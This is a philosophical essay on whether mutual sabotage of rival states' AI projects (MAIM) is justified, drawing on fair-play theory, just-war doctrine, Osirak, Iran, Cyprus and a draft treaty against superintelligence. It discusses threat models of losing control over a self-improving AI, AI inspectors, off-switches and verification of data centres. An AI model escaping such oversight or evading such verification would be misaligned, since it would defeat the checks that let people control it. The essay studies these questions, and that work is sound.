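Nobody knows the true figures. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both a deterrence regime and a race raise the risk of escalation. It also raises the concern that states under such a regime would still want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals. If this made the systems more inclined to seek power, MAIM could increase the risk of losing control of AI, which it was meant to reduce.

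Blocking a monopoly might help outsiders less than it helps the leading states. A small country can sometimes play two great powers off against each other, as Yugoslavia and Egypt did in the Cold War. But two great powers can also divide smaller countries between them.

Even if outsiders did benefit, that alone would not oblige them to accept the burdens. The best argument that it would comes from H. L. A. Hart's *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), and philosophers call it the principle of fair play. Hart says that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. If the farmers along a river agree to take less water in a drought, a neighbour who benefits from the fuller river should take less as well.

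Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of you a day to run it, playing records and telling amusing stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day, even though you have benefited from your neighbours giving up theirs. He argues that people cannot give you something you didn't ask for and then demand payment.

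People and states with no say in MAIM cannot opt out of whatever protection it provides, so receiving that protection is not evidence that they want it on these terms.

Nozick's example helps his case a little too much, because the entertainment is trivial. George Klosko argues that some public goods, such as national defence, are so important that people may owe a fair share of their cost even if they never chose to accept them. This seems right, since someone who lives behind a flood wall can't refuse to help maintain it just because nobody asked him. Protection from an uncontrolled superintelligence would surely be that important.

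But Klosko also requires that the benefits be worth the burdens and that people share both fairly. MAIM guarantees neither, and it lets the leading states decide alone how much harm outsiders will bear. It is also not clearly the kind of joint enterprise Hart had in mind, since its members hold back out of fear and its minimal form has no shared rules.

Hart's principle would require little of outsiders in any case. Under it, those who benefit must show the same restraint as everyone else, and most countries are already not building superintelligence. The principle might give a leading state grounds to complain if one of these countries secretly hosted a dangerous project, but it would not oblige Bahrain to let its government's website go down or Pakistanis to go without their payments app.

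A leading state might still be justified in causing such harm if it were the only way to prevent something far worse. But the justification would be the danger, not a debt that the victims owed. A government may be right to flood a farmer's field to save a city, but it should still pay him for the crop, even if his daughter lives in the city.

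## Can self-defence justify mutual sabotage without consent?

Someone who sees a drunk driver heading for a crowd may shoot out his tyres. She does not need his consent, and it does not matter whether he could do the same to her. If one state's attempt to dominate through superintelligence puts other states in similar danger, they may be entitled to stop it, regardless of what they have agreed to.

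Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND called MAIM's threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, replied that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression", and that rivals could consider the pursuit of total dominance an act of war.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a threat of sabotage can be unilateral, coercive and defensive at once. Similarly, a householder who orders a burglar out at gunpoint decides on her own to coerce him in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja still need to show that the rival has done something that makes coercing it permissible.

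### Forfeiture

The self-defence argument depends on forfeiture, which means losing the right not to be attacked or obstructed because one has wrongfully threatened others. A state that imposes a grave and unjustified risk on others forfeits this right. A state does this if it bids for dominance or starts an intelligence recursion it may be unable to control. Its rivals therefore do not wrong it by disabling its AI project, as long as they use no more force than they need.

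An uncontrolled recursion fits this argument well because, like drunk driving, it can endanger others without anyone intending harm. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. A 1% chance of killing 100 million people amounts to a million expected deaths, and no government has a right to impose that risk on foreigners so that its companies can work faster. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would be justifiably alarmed, so a state's allies might be as entitled to intervene as its rivals.

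Seeking dominance is a less obvious wrong, because the harm depends on what the winner decides to do. Delaney points out that the United States might not think it worth overthrowing the Chinese government even if it could. A confrontation could divert resources from very fast economic growth, and a few surviving Chinese missiles would put American cities at risk. But China would then depend on American self-interest for its survival. A state that sets out to make every other state helpless probably wrongs them even before it gives any of them an order. Merely wanting the best AI is not obviously wrong, but other states may be unable to tell which aim a state has.

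A danger, however large, involves no forfeiture of rights unless somebody is at fault. An avalanche, for example, endangers a village without wronging it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2007) raises a related point in *Comment on Striking First*, a reply to Michael Doyle's lectures on preventive war. He objects that Doyle's account lacks the traditional requirement of a just cause, which restricts the kinds of goal a state may fight for.

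Forfeiture is also one-sided. The drunk driver may not shoot back at the woman who is trying to stop him, and a state whose project wrongfully endangers others would likewise be wrong to defend its data centres. This is an odd basis for a standoff in which every leading state has the same licence to sabotage the others, because self-defence justifies each attack only if the target of that attack has done wrong.

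### How close must the danger be?

The UN Charter allows states to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. Many governments think they may also act against an imminent attack, and often cite a standard from the 1840s. British forces had burned the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels from the American side of the Niagara River. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defence must be instant and leave no time for deliberation.

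Requiring states to wait rather than strike first once made good sense. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan notes that war is usually disastrous for everyone and that a country could often still defend itself successfully after its enemy had struck. The requirement makes less sense if the first attack would leave a country unable to defend itself, which is what MAIM's proponents fear from a rival with superintelligence.

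Imminence may therefore matter mainly as a sign that force is necessary. Soldiers fighting a defensive war may attack enemies who are asleep or retreating, even though those enemies pose no imminent threat. David Rodin used this as an objection to the view that national defence is a form of individual self-defence, and *War as Self-Defense* (McMahan 2004) defends that view against him. The example supports MAIM only a little, because sleeping soldiers belong to an army that is already fighting an unjust war, whereas the staff of an AI laboratory have attacked nobody.

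Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to regard a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat. A rival that already has superintelligence may be one, but maiming attacks are supposed to happen before a rival gets that far, so most of them would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) made the same criticism of the Bush administration's 2002 national security strategy, which called a policy of preventive war "preemption".

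Michael Walzer proposed a standard between the two in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought a state could strike first against a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy has shown a clear intention to do harm, its active preparations make that intention a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and moved its army into Sinai.

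An intelligence recursion would be active preparation, and waiting might well make things worse, but hostile intention is harder to find. American companies say they want to build superintelligence, but none says it wants to harm China. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. An anxious official in Beijing might read this as a plan for dominance, but it is much weaker evidence of hostile intention than an army massing on a border.

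For loss of control, Walzer's first element needs changing, because nobody intends the disaster. Recklessness seems a reasonable substitute, since people may stop a drunk driver who means no harm. The state running the project would be reckless only if it knew, or at least had every reason to know, that the project was dangerous.

Mazarr doubts there will be a moment when the threat becomes great enough to justify an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with some fields, such as biology, too complex for even very intelligent AI to master quickly. If he is right, a preventive attack will always seem premature, but if AI advances faster than he expects, the right moment could pass within a few months.

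### Osirak and Iran

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981 is a useful test because Israel openly justified it as self-defence. Iraq was clearly hostile, since it considered itself at war with Israel. But its preparations were less advanced. The reactor was not yet running, and Iraq had accepted international inspections. Israel's best argument was that it would soon have lost the opportunity to attack, because bombing the reactor once it was running might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

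In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government thought Israel had violated the Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means.

Some people later became more sympathetic to Israel. In a 2002 article against invading Iraq, Walzer suggested that the gap between pre-emption and prevention had perhaps narrowed. He mentioned that people cite Osirak as a case where the threat was not imminent but only an immediate attack could deal with it.

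It is doubtful that the attack dealt with it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Iraq, which had been drifting towards a weapons programme, to start a determined and secret one. Sabotage might similarly lead a government to move its AI research somewhere its rivals could not see.

Hendrycks and Khoja's own comparison is with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations need, and the day before the Israeli attack the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. But American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days after Israel attacked, so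 force was hardly the last resort. The strikes did not end the dispute either, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. The Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes, but that is weak evidence of approval because the United States has a veto.

Anyone who disabled an AI project could cite fewer grounds for doing so than there were for acting against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors had a standard by which to judge it, but no state has promised not to start an intelligence recursion. Uranium enriched to 60% also has few civilian uses, whereas the computers that might run a recursion can serve ordinary customers.

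The case for stopping an AI project could be stronger in one respect than the case for stopping Iran's nuclear programme. Other states could probably have deterred a nuclear-armed Iran, as they deter other nuclear powers, but the worry behind MAIM is that AI could give rise to a state that nobody could deter.

### What else could a threatened state do?

The philosopher John Lango applies the just war principles of legitimate authority, just cause, last resort and proportionality to preventive military action against weapons of mass destruction. Maiming attacks ought to meet at least the same tests, and last resort may be the hardest of them. (No accountable body at present has the authority to judge whether an AI project is too dangerous.)

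Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Rivals could also use that time to go public with their evidence, propose a joint halt, or offer to limit their own research in return. So a longer recursion is easier to sabotage, but it also makes it harder to argue that there was no alternative. If a recursion takes only days, sabotage may be the only option, but the rival may not notice until too late.

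A state worried only about a rival's dominance could also try to keep up. Delaney observes that China might avoid falling behind by stealing American models, which would do less damage than wrecking the computers that trained them. Theft would be a poor response to the danger of losing control of AI, though, since it would give a second government a possibly uncontrollable system.

Mazarr recommends formal pledges not to attack each other's AI, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend making a country resilient enough to withstand the shocks. A threatened state does not have to try every conceivable alternative before it acts, and resilience would help little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled. But if either plan offered good protection against a rival's new weapons, attacking the rival's laboratory would no longer be necessary.

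MAIM's escalation ladder can help to meet the requirement of last resort, because a state that starts with small measures gives its rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can use early escalation to signal that its rival has crossed a line, but this works only if the rival recognises the escalation. A developer that doesn't know why its model performs badly has received no warning, so covert sabotage doesn't provide the chance to stop that makes small measures easier to defend.

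Proportionality depends on how much danger an attack removes. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without ending them. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises he has seen, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects carried on more slowly.

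A delay can still be very valuable if people use it to make AI safer. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year's delay would reduce this to 9%. An attack would then be worth making only if it added less than one percentage point to the risk of something equally bad, such as a nuclear war. A limited cyberattack might meet this condition, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country probably would not.

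### A licence for every rival

None of these tests depends on whether the defender's own projects are exposed to sabotage. A police officer in a bulletproof vest is justified in stopping a gunman who has no protection. Exposure also does not excuse a wrongful attack. A duellist who kills his opponent is not excused because he might have died too.

Symmetry might help indirectly, because a government that expects sabotage in return has a reason to check its intelligence before acting. That could improve its decisions, but being careful does not give it a right to attack that it otherwise lacks.

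The philosopher David Luban gives a reason to think that symmetry makes matters worse. In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) describes the argument for preventive war as resting on the claims that war would protect something worth protecting and that fighting now is better than fighting later. Both may be true in a particular case, but he thinks there would be far too many wars if states generally followed a rule that let them act on such claims.

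He gives four reasons. First, the rule would permit more wars. Second, it would permit them in situations where reasonable people disagree about the danger and frightened people judge badly. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years, and once the war has started nobody can find out whether the fear was justified. Third, the rule would turn rivals into threats to each other, since each would know the other might strike first. Fourth, governments would abuse it by exaggerating threats, as he thinks the United States did over Iraq in 2003. The first three objections apply even if every government is honest.

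Luban mentions that Henry Kissinger, who was no dove, warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle available to every nation. Under that principle, India and Pakistan could each justify attacking the other. The Mises Review quotes a critic who noticed that the American case for preventive war would also justify attacks on the United States. The Bush administration was threatening Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but would never have conceded that any of them had a right to attack America in self-defence.

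MAIM's proponents concede something like this, since they wrote in TIME that they expected America's rivals to reason as Washington would. Luban objects to this even-handedness, even though it seemed to make MAIM fairer than one-sided enforcement.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the resulting trap, in which I may have to shoot you in self-defence to stop you from shooting me in self-defence. Shue explains how a rule against striking first prevents this. If states rarely attack first, each is safer waiting to see what the other does, and knowing that the same is true of its rival makes waiting safer still. Permitting first strikes gives each state more reason to fear one, and so more reason to strike first. Arnold describes the same spiral for AI in AI Frontiers. A government that believes its rival is about to sabotage its project may sabotage the rival's project first.

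One argument for permitting sabotage is deterrence. Scoblete (2012), in *Preemption and International Law*, quotes Mario Loyola as saying that early pre-emption must become a generally accepted norm, or the threat of it will not deter anyone. Loyola thought that relying on sanctions had signalled to Iran that it would have several years free of risk. Similarly, if everyone knew that a recursion would provoke sabotage, perhaps nobody would start one, and there would be nothing to attack. A norm limited to recursion would also be much narrower than the doctrine Luban criticised. But MAIM's minimal form allows any state to attack any project it finds intolerable, which is fairly close to that doctrine.

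Luban and Shue both allow exceptions. Luban would let a state wage preventive war against a rogue state that threatens its people or territory, not merely its prosperity. Neither the United States nor China would call itself a rogue state, though each might call the other one. Shue would allow a first strike against terrorists who will attack no matter what others do, since it cannot make them more hostile. MAIM cannot rely on Shue's exception, because it is meant to deter states, and a state that responds to threats may also respond to restraint.

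### False alarms

Dipert argues in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* that preventive war raises moral questions that depend on what a government can know. Even a small error rate adds up when governments make such judgements year after year.

Suppose each of three rivals has a 5% chance a year of wrongly judging a harmless project intolerable and attacking it. Over five years they make fifteen judgements between them, so the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

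The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that it never changes, that the states' errors are independent of each other and from year to year, and that every such error leads to an attack. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in five years | Average number of mistaken attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three states, independent errors, 5% a year | 54% | 0.75 |
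| Three states that always err together, 5% a year | 23% | 0.75 |
| Three states, each judging the other two separately, 5% for each judgement | 79% | 1.5 |
| Three states, independent errors, 1% a year because of better verification | 14% | 0.15 |
| One enforcer, 5% a year | 23% | 0.25 |

If the three governments see the same misleading evidence, they will tend to be wrong at the same time. This makes a mistaken attack less likely in any given year, but the average number of mistaken attacks stays the same, because all three governments attack when they are wrong. Three simultaneous attacks might also be much harder to contain than three separate ones. Better verification helps more, since it reduces both the yearly chance of a mistaken attack and the average number.

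A single enforcer would make a third as many mistakes as three independent ones. It might be less careful if it had no retaliation to fear, but its yearly error rate would have to rise from 5% to about 14% before mistaken attacks became as likely as they are with three states.

False alarms matter especially for an argument from forfeiture, because the owner of a harmless project has forfeited nothing. Suppose ten projects in a hundred are dangerous, and states recognise and attack eight of them. If they also attack 5% of the other ninety, they will attack four or five harmless projects, so more than a third of their attacks will hit harmless projects. An attacker who makes an honest mistake may be partly excused, but still ought to compensate the victim. A state that attacks in secret is unlikely to do so.

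In Arnold's example of such a mistake, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Counting chips and data centres can also lead a government to underestimate a rival, since better algorithms and more efficient learning from data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. A government might also understate its progress on purpose, and a rival that suspected this would have trouble believing even honest reassurances.

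An agreed threshold would help, but a recursion may not be a very good one. MIRI's essay says that a red line must be one a state has to cross to do the forbidden thing, and that rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks fully automated research is about as late a threshold as there could be, which leaves little room for error. A developer could also approach that threshold gradually, handing over slightly more of the work with each new model, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Even the developer might not know how close it was, because it cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make the model more capable after training it.

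Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to recognise a dangerous project before it can threaten to attack it, and it needs inspections to do that. He would prefer an earlier and more visible threshold, such as making the most advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. This would be easier to check but would also stop much harmless work.

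MAIM's proponents reply that vague thresholds often deter. No rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the United States must be to provoke a nuclear response. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said precisely what a Russian jet must do before someone shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its jets would never be shot down.

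These examples illustrate deterrence well but help less with forfeiture, because a government that honestly and reasonably believes its project is acceptable is not obviously at fault. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the law constrains people with vague words such as "reasonable". But in law, a judge who hears both sides decides what was reasonable, and MAIM's minimal form has no such judge.

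### Is a race any safer?

Some false alarms might be acceptable if the alternative were much worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with racing, using a table of payoffs. As supporters of a race see it, two states that both hold back get 3 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 2 each. Each state therefore gets more by racing, whatever the other does.

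The two philosophers think this understates the danger. They reduce the payoff from a mutual race to 1 each, because of risks such as nuclear war and loss of control, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain complete dominance. They intend these figures only to show the order of preference. On these figures, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if its rival is certain to race, it still does better to race than to hold back (1 instead of 0), so each needs a way to keep the other from starting. They consider both deterrence and cooperation as ways to do this.

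But they cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear war. Deterrence works only if the leading states all understand and believe in it, and there may always be someone who does not. If AI helps developers defend their projects against cyberattacks, states may be left with only the threat of missile strikes.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a moral defence of sabotage than for a strategic one. A government choosing between two dangerous policies may reasonably take a chance on either. But a government that deliberately harms another state to avert a danger needs good grounds for thinking that the harm will avert it. It is not enough that sabotage may be no worse than the alternative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is most worth considering when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is imminent and states have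 few other means of limiting the risk. These conditions are close to Walzer's idea of a sufficient threat and much narrower than a standing licence to sabotage.

### A saboteur with a project of its own

Suppose China disables an American recursion while running one itself. If the American project was about to escape control, the attack might still have protected everyone, and people in Brazil or Nigeria could be glad of it. But China should stop its own recursion too, just as a drunk driver who keeps another from hitting a crowd by forcing him off the road should still stop his own car.

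The attack is much harder to justify as a defence against dominance. If China slowed its rival and carried on with its own project, it would be bringing about the kind of dominance it claimed to be preventing, with itself as the dominant state. *Against racing to AGI* describes slowing down competitors as one of the two priorities of a state that is racing. The only reason it does not count MAIM as racing is that each side's deterrence slows the other. A saboteur that does not accept limits on its own research is using sabotage to compete. Its attack also fails the test of necessity, because it could have offered to stop its own project if its rival did the same.

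Delaney expects the United States would respond fiercely to such an attack. He also thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably be willing to restrain its own. If so, the awkward case may be rare, but the saboteur should still have to show its restraint. The Security Council similarly called for inspections in Israel after the Osirak strike. A state that wants to stop a rival's recursion could begin by letting others see that it is not running one.

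### A project run safely

A state might instead run a recursion so carefully that the risk of losing control is very low. Its engineers test each new system thoroughly and can stop the process at any time. By Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning, rivals would still have a motive to sabotage the project, because they fear being dominated. Better safety work could even alarm them more, since an obedient superintelligence would be a more reliable weapon.

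The argument from recklessness fails here, so the self-defence justification depends on whether the state is wrongfully seeking dominance. If it sincerely intends to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, its only failing is that it cannot prove this, and people don't usually forfeit their rights because they can't prove their intentions. Rivals might still be justified in stopping the project as the lesser evil, if the danger to them was great enough, but they would be harming an innocent party and would owe it compensation.

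The state would be more at fault if it could offer some reassurance and refused. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would want to accept such a strict limit. If it did, China would still need a way to confirm that the safeguard was there and that nobody had built a second system without it.

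## What would an explicit agreement add?

A state that wants to prove its AI project is harmless needs an inspector its rivals trust, and needs to know what they will do if the inspector isn't satisfied. States usually settle such matters by treaty. A treaty could also provide the informed consent that tacit MAIM lacks, because the governments that signed it would know what they were agreeing to. Dozens of governments have already signed treaties that allow others to intervene on their territory later, perhaps by force.

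### Consent given in advance

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, its Greek and Turkish communities shared power under a constitution that neither liked much. Under the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Cyprus promised not to unite with another country or split in two, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution. If someone broke the treaty, the guarantors had to consult each other. If they could not agree on joint measures, Article IV let each of them "take action" alone, but only to restore the arrangements of 1960.

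In July 1974 officers who wanted union with Greece, backed by the military government in Athens, overthrew President Makarios. Turkey consulted Britain, which declined to join in, and invaded five days after the coup, citing Article IV of the treaty. The coup soon collapsed, but in August the Turkish army advanced again. It took more than a third of the island and is still there, so one of the treaty's guarantors brought about the partition that the treaty had forbidden.

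The parties had never agreed on what "take action" meant. Turkey thought it included military force, while Cyprus had argued since the 1960s that it could not, because the UN Charter bans force and prevails over other treaties. Cyprus's signature did not settle what it had consented to, and each guarantor could judge for itself.

The African Union gave that judgement to its members collectively. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Only the Assembly, in which every member has a seat, can decide to use this right, and the same article forbids individual members to interfere in each other's affairs. According to Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022), the Union had not yet used the provision, and scholars disagree about how much it permits.

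The African Union came close to intervening without consent in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 peacekeepers for Burundi and threatened to send them without the government's agreement. Burundi's president said his people would fight them. The next month the Union's Assembly decided not to deploy the force. Burundi had accepted the Union's right to intervene under Article 4(h) years earlier, but when it objected, the other members were not willing to override it.

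In *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, Wippman treats as unresolved whether a state can bind itself in advance to accept intervention. In his view, wrongful intervention is best understood as intervention against the will of the state. But if a state signed a treaty allowing intervention and now objects, someone has to decide whether the treaty or the objection counts as its will.

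International law generally presumes that whoever effectively controls a country speaks for it. A government could therefore cancel its predecessor's consent by objecting. In Cyprus, the leaders of the coup might even have been entitled to refuse an intervention against it. This rule would make advance consent nearly useless for AI, since a government tempted to start an intelligence recursion is the one that would withdraw consent. But if no government can ever withdraw, one set of ministers can give up their successors' right to refuse a foreign attack.

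The ban on force is a further obstacle, because a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and a state that is fighting back evidently does not want the force its treaty allowed. A treaty could certainly authorise inspections, and probably covert disruption short of force, but it is doubtful that it could authorise missile strikes over the targeted government's objections.

### A treaty against superintelligence

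In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear above all that nobody could control a superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore ban everyone from building one until it is safe, which they think could take decades. MAIM's proponents, by contrast, would let AI advance as long as nobody rushed to gain dominance.

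The draft treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps computers perform during training. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum.

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who wanted to break the limit quickly would need a larger cluster, which inspectors are supposed to know about.

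Article XII, on "Protective Actions", permits the equivalent of a maiming attack. Any party may act, alone and without anyone's permission, against any state or other actor, signatory or not. The party needs credible evidence that the target is breaking the limits, or is about to break them, in order to build superintelligence. It does not have to prove this aim, because Article II presumes it of anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation.

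The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force, but it may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

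In return, the parties promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action which meets the article's requirements is not aggression and does not justify the use of force. This is close to consent in Simmons's strict sense, which obliges the consenting party not to interfere. The United States would promise not to retaliate if China disabled an American data centre in a way that met those requirements.

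Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to state the threats explicitly, partly because a clear threat deters better and partly because written conditions make the power harder to abuse.

### What a signature would settle

The arrangements differ most in who decides and in whether a state can get out:

| Arrangement | Who decides to act | Trigger | Can the target leave? |
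|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal MAIM | Any rival | Whatever that rival finds intolerable | There is nothing to leave |
| *Treaty of Guarantee* | Each guarantor, if joint action fails | A breach of the treaty | The treaty has no withdrawal clause |
| African Union, Article 4(h) | The Assembly | War crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity | Yes, after a year's notice |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Any party | Credible evidence of a breach of the limits | Yes, after a year's notice, but it remains a target |

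Article XII would fix several problems with implied consent. Governments would know they were being asked to consent, and they could read the terms, debate them in parliament and decline. An attacker would have to identify itself. The parties would also be consenting to a rule that specifies which activity triggers it and which methods it permits. The rule is much weaker on who decides whether a project has triggered it.

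Suppose China suspects a hidden American training run. Under the draft treaty, it notifies the United States, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If China is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and once the treaty's Executive Council approves one, the United States has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Council needs consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so the United States could block the inspection.

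China could then attack anyway, since Article XII requires no authorisation. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and China could block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate would not help much, because it covers only attacks that meet the requirements, and the United States would almost certainly say this one did not.

These procedures are still a great improvement on minimal MAIM. A government that refused an inspection would look guilty, and routine monitoring under the treaty would give rivals much better information than they have now. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that parties will wait for a ruling before they act, but concede no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

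Other countries would be consenting to something vaguer, because they would be accepting later changes to the treaty as well as its original terms. The Council can amend the treaty by its own consensus, and in an emergency the head of its technical body can change the limits at once for thirty days. Brazil might sign a treaty that allowed its national AI project, then learn that the project had become a target.

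The draft treaty also makes targets of states that never sign, even though they have not consented to it and it cannot bind them. A state that withdraws must first remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision, and under Article XV it can face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

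This makes Wippman's question less important, because a state that refuses the treaty is still exposed to attack. There may be good reasons for that, but if a state is a target whether it signs, refuses or leaves, its consent cannot be what makes attacking it permissible. The draft relies instead on self-defence, which it extends to pre-emptive action against superintelligence. A signature would have the more modest effect of settling how much force a state may use, against what, and after what warning.

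### Answering for an attack

In 2004, Buchanan and Keohane proposed institutions that would help to supply the missing judge. They thought preventive force could sometimes be justified against a risk of sudden, massive harm, but only within institutions that held states to account before and after they used it.

Before attacking, a state would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation after the attack. If the investigators found that the threat had not been real, the attacker would face penalties, such as having to compensate the country it had attacked. States that had wrongly opposed a justified attack would also be held accountable, for instance by having to bear some of the costs. If the Council failed to act, the state might take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would be accountable in the same way.

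Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company has begun an intelligence recursion. Under this scheme, China would have to present its evidence, such as an employee's testimony that people no longer direct the research. The United States could respond by letting inspectors watch its researchers at work. It would then have a hearing, which it would not get under minimal MAIM, and the inspections might show that China had mistaken heavily AI-assisted research for a recursion.

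The hearing would be difficult to hold. China might expose its informant by presenting the evidence. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, and Beijing would not regard a coalition of democracies as neutral. There might also be too little time for a hearing if the recursion took only weeks to produce superintelligence.

Accountability after an attack depends on evidence that the attack could destroy. Investigators could search Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, but they might learn little from a burnt-out data centre. An agreement could require developers to keep sealed copies of their records elsewhere. It would also help if the agreement made recursion itself the offence, meaning AI systems designing their successors without human direction. Investigators could then check whether this had been happening, without having to guess whether the United States would have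 come to dominate the world.

Penalties deter less as the stakes rise. Suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the attacker, and that the penalty is 25 if the project turns out to be harmless. If *p* is the probability that the project is dangerous, and we ignore the other downsides of attacking, the attacker gains on average when 100*p* is more than 25(1 − *p*). It will therefore attack if it is more than 20% sure that the project is dangerous. If it thinks its survival is at stake and values stopping the project at 1,000, it will attack if it is more than about 2.4% sure. A frightened government would act on weak evidence and accept the penalty, so for AI the hearing beforehand matters more than the penalty.

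### Inspectors and off-switches

MAIM's proponents want an agreement too. Hendrycks and Khoja call its escalation ladders, transparency and verification "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They also think governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that an existing standoff would provide one. Inspections could later supplement espionage and sabotage as the basis of deterrence.

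An agreement could plausibly come about this way, and the ABM Treaty did follow years of nuclear deterrence. But a threat can make an agreement enforceable without making it legitimate. Any legitimacy the agreement conferred would begin when states made it, so it could not justify the sabotage that had led them to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja mention verification measures such as checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. In the original proposal, an AI inspector might read code and commands on site and report only whether a dangerous activity was under way, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Each government would then have to trust the inspector and whoever built it, as well as the chips, which American companies mostly design. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to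 explain whether its H20 chips had back doors. Nvidia denied that they did.

A joint off-switch would let states stop a project without attacking it. Scher and colleagues left such measures out of their draft but describe several. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. States could also put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

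Consent would be much easier to establish under an explicit agreement than under tacit MAIM. A government that had helped a rival install an off-switch in its own data centres could hardly say it had never agreed to let the rival use it. Shutting down a cluster remotely would also injure nobody in the building, though people elsewhere might lose services that ran on it.

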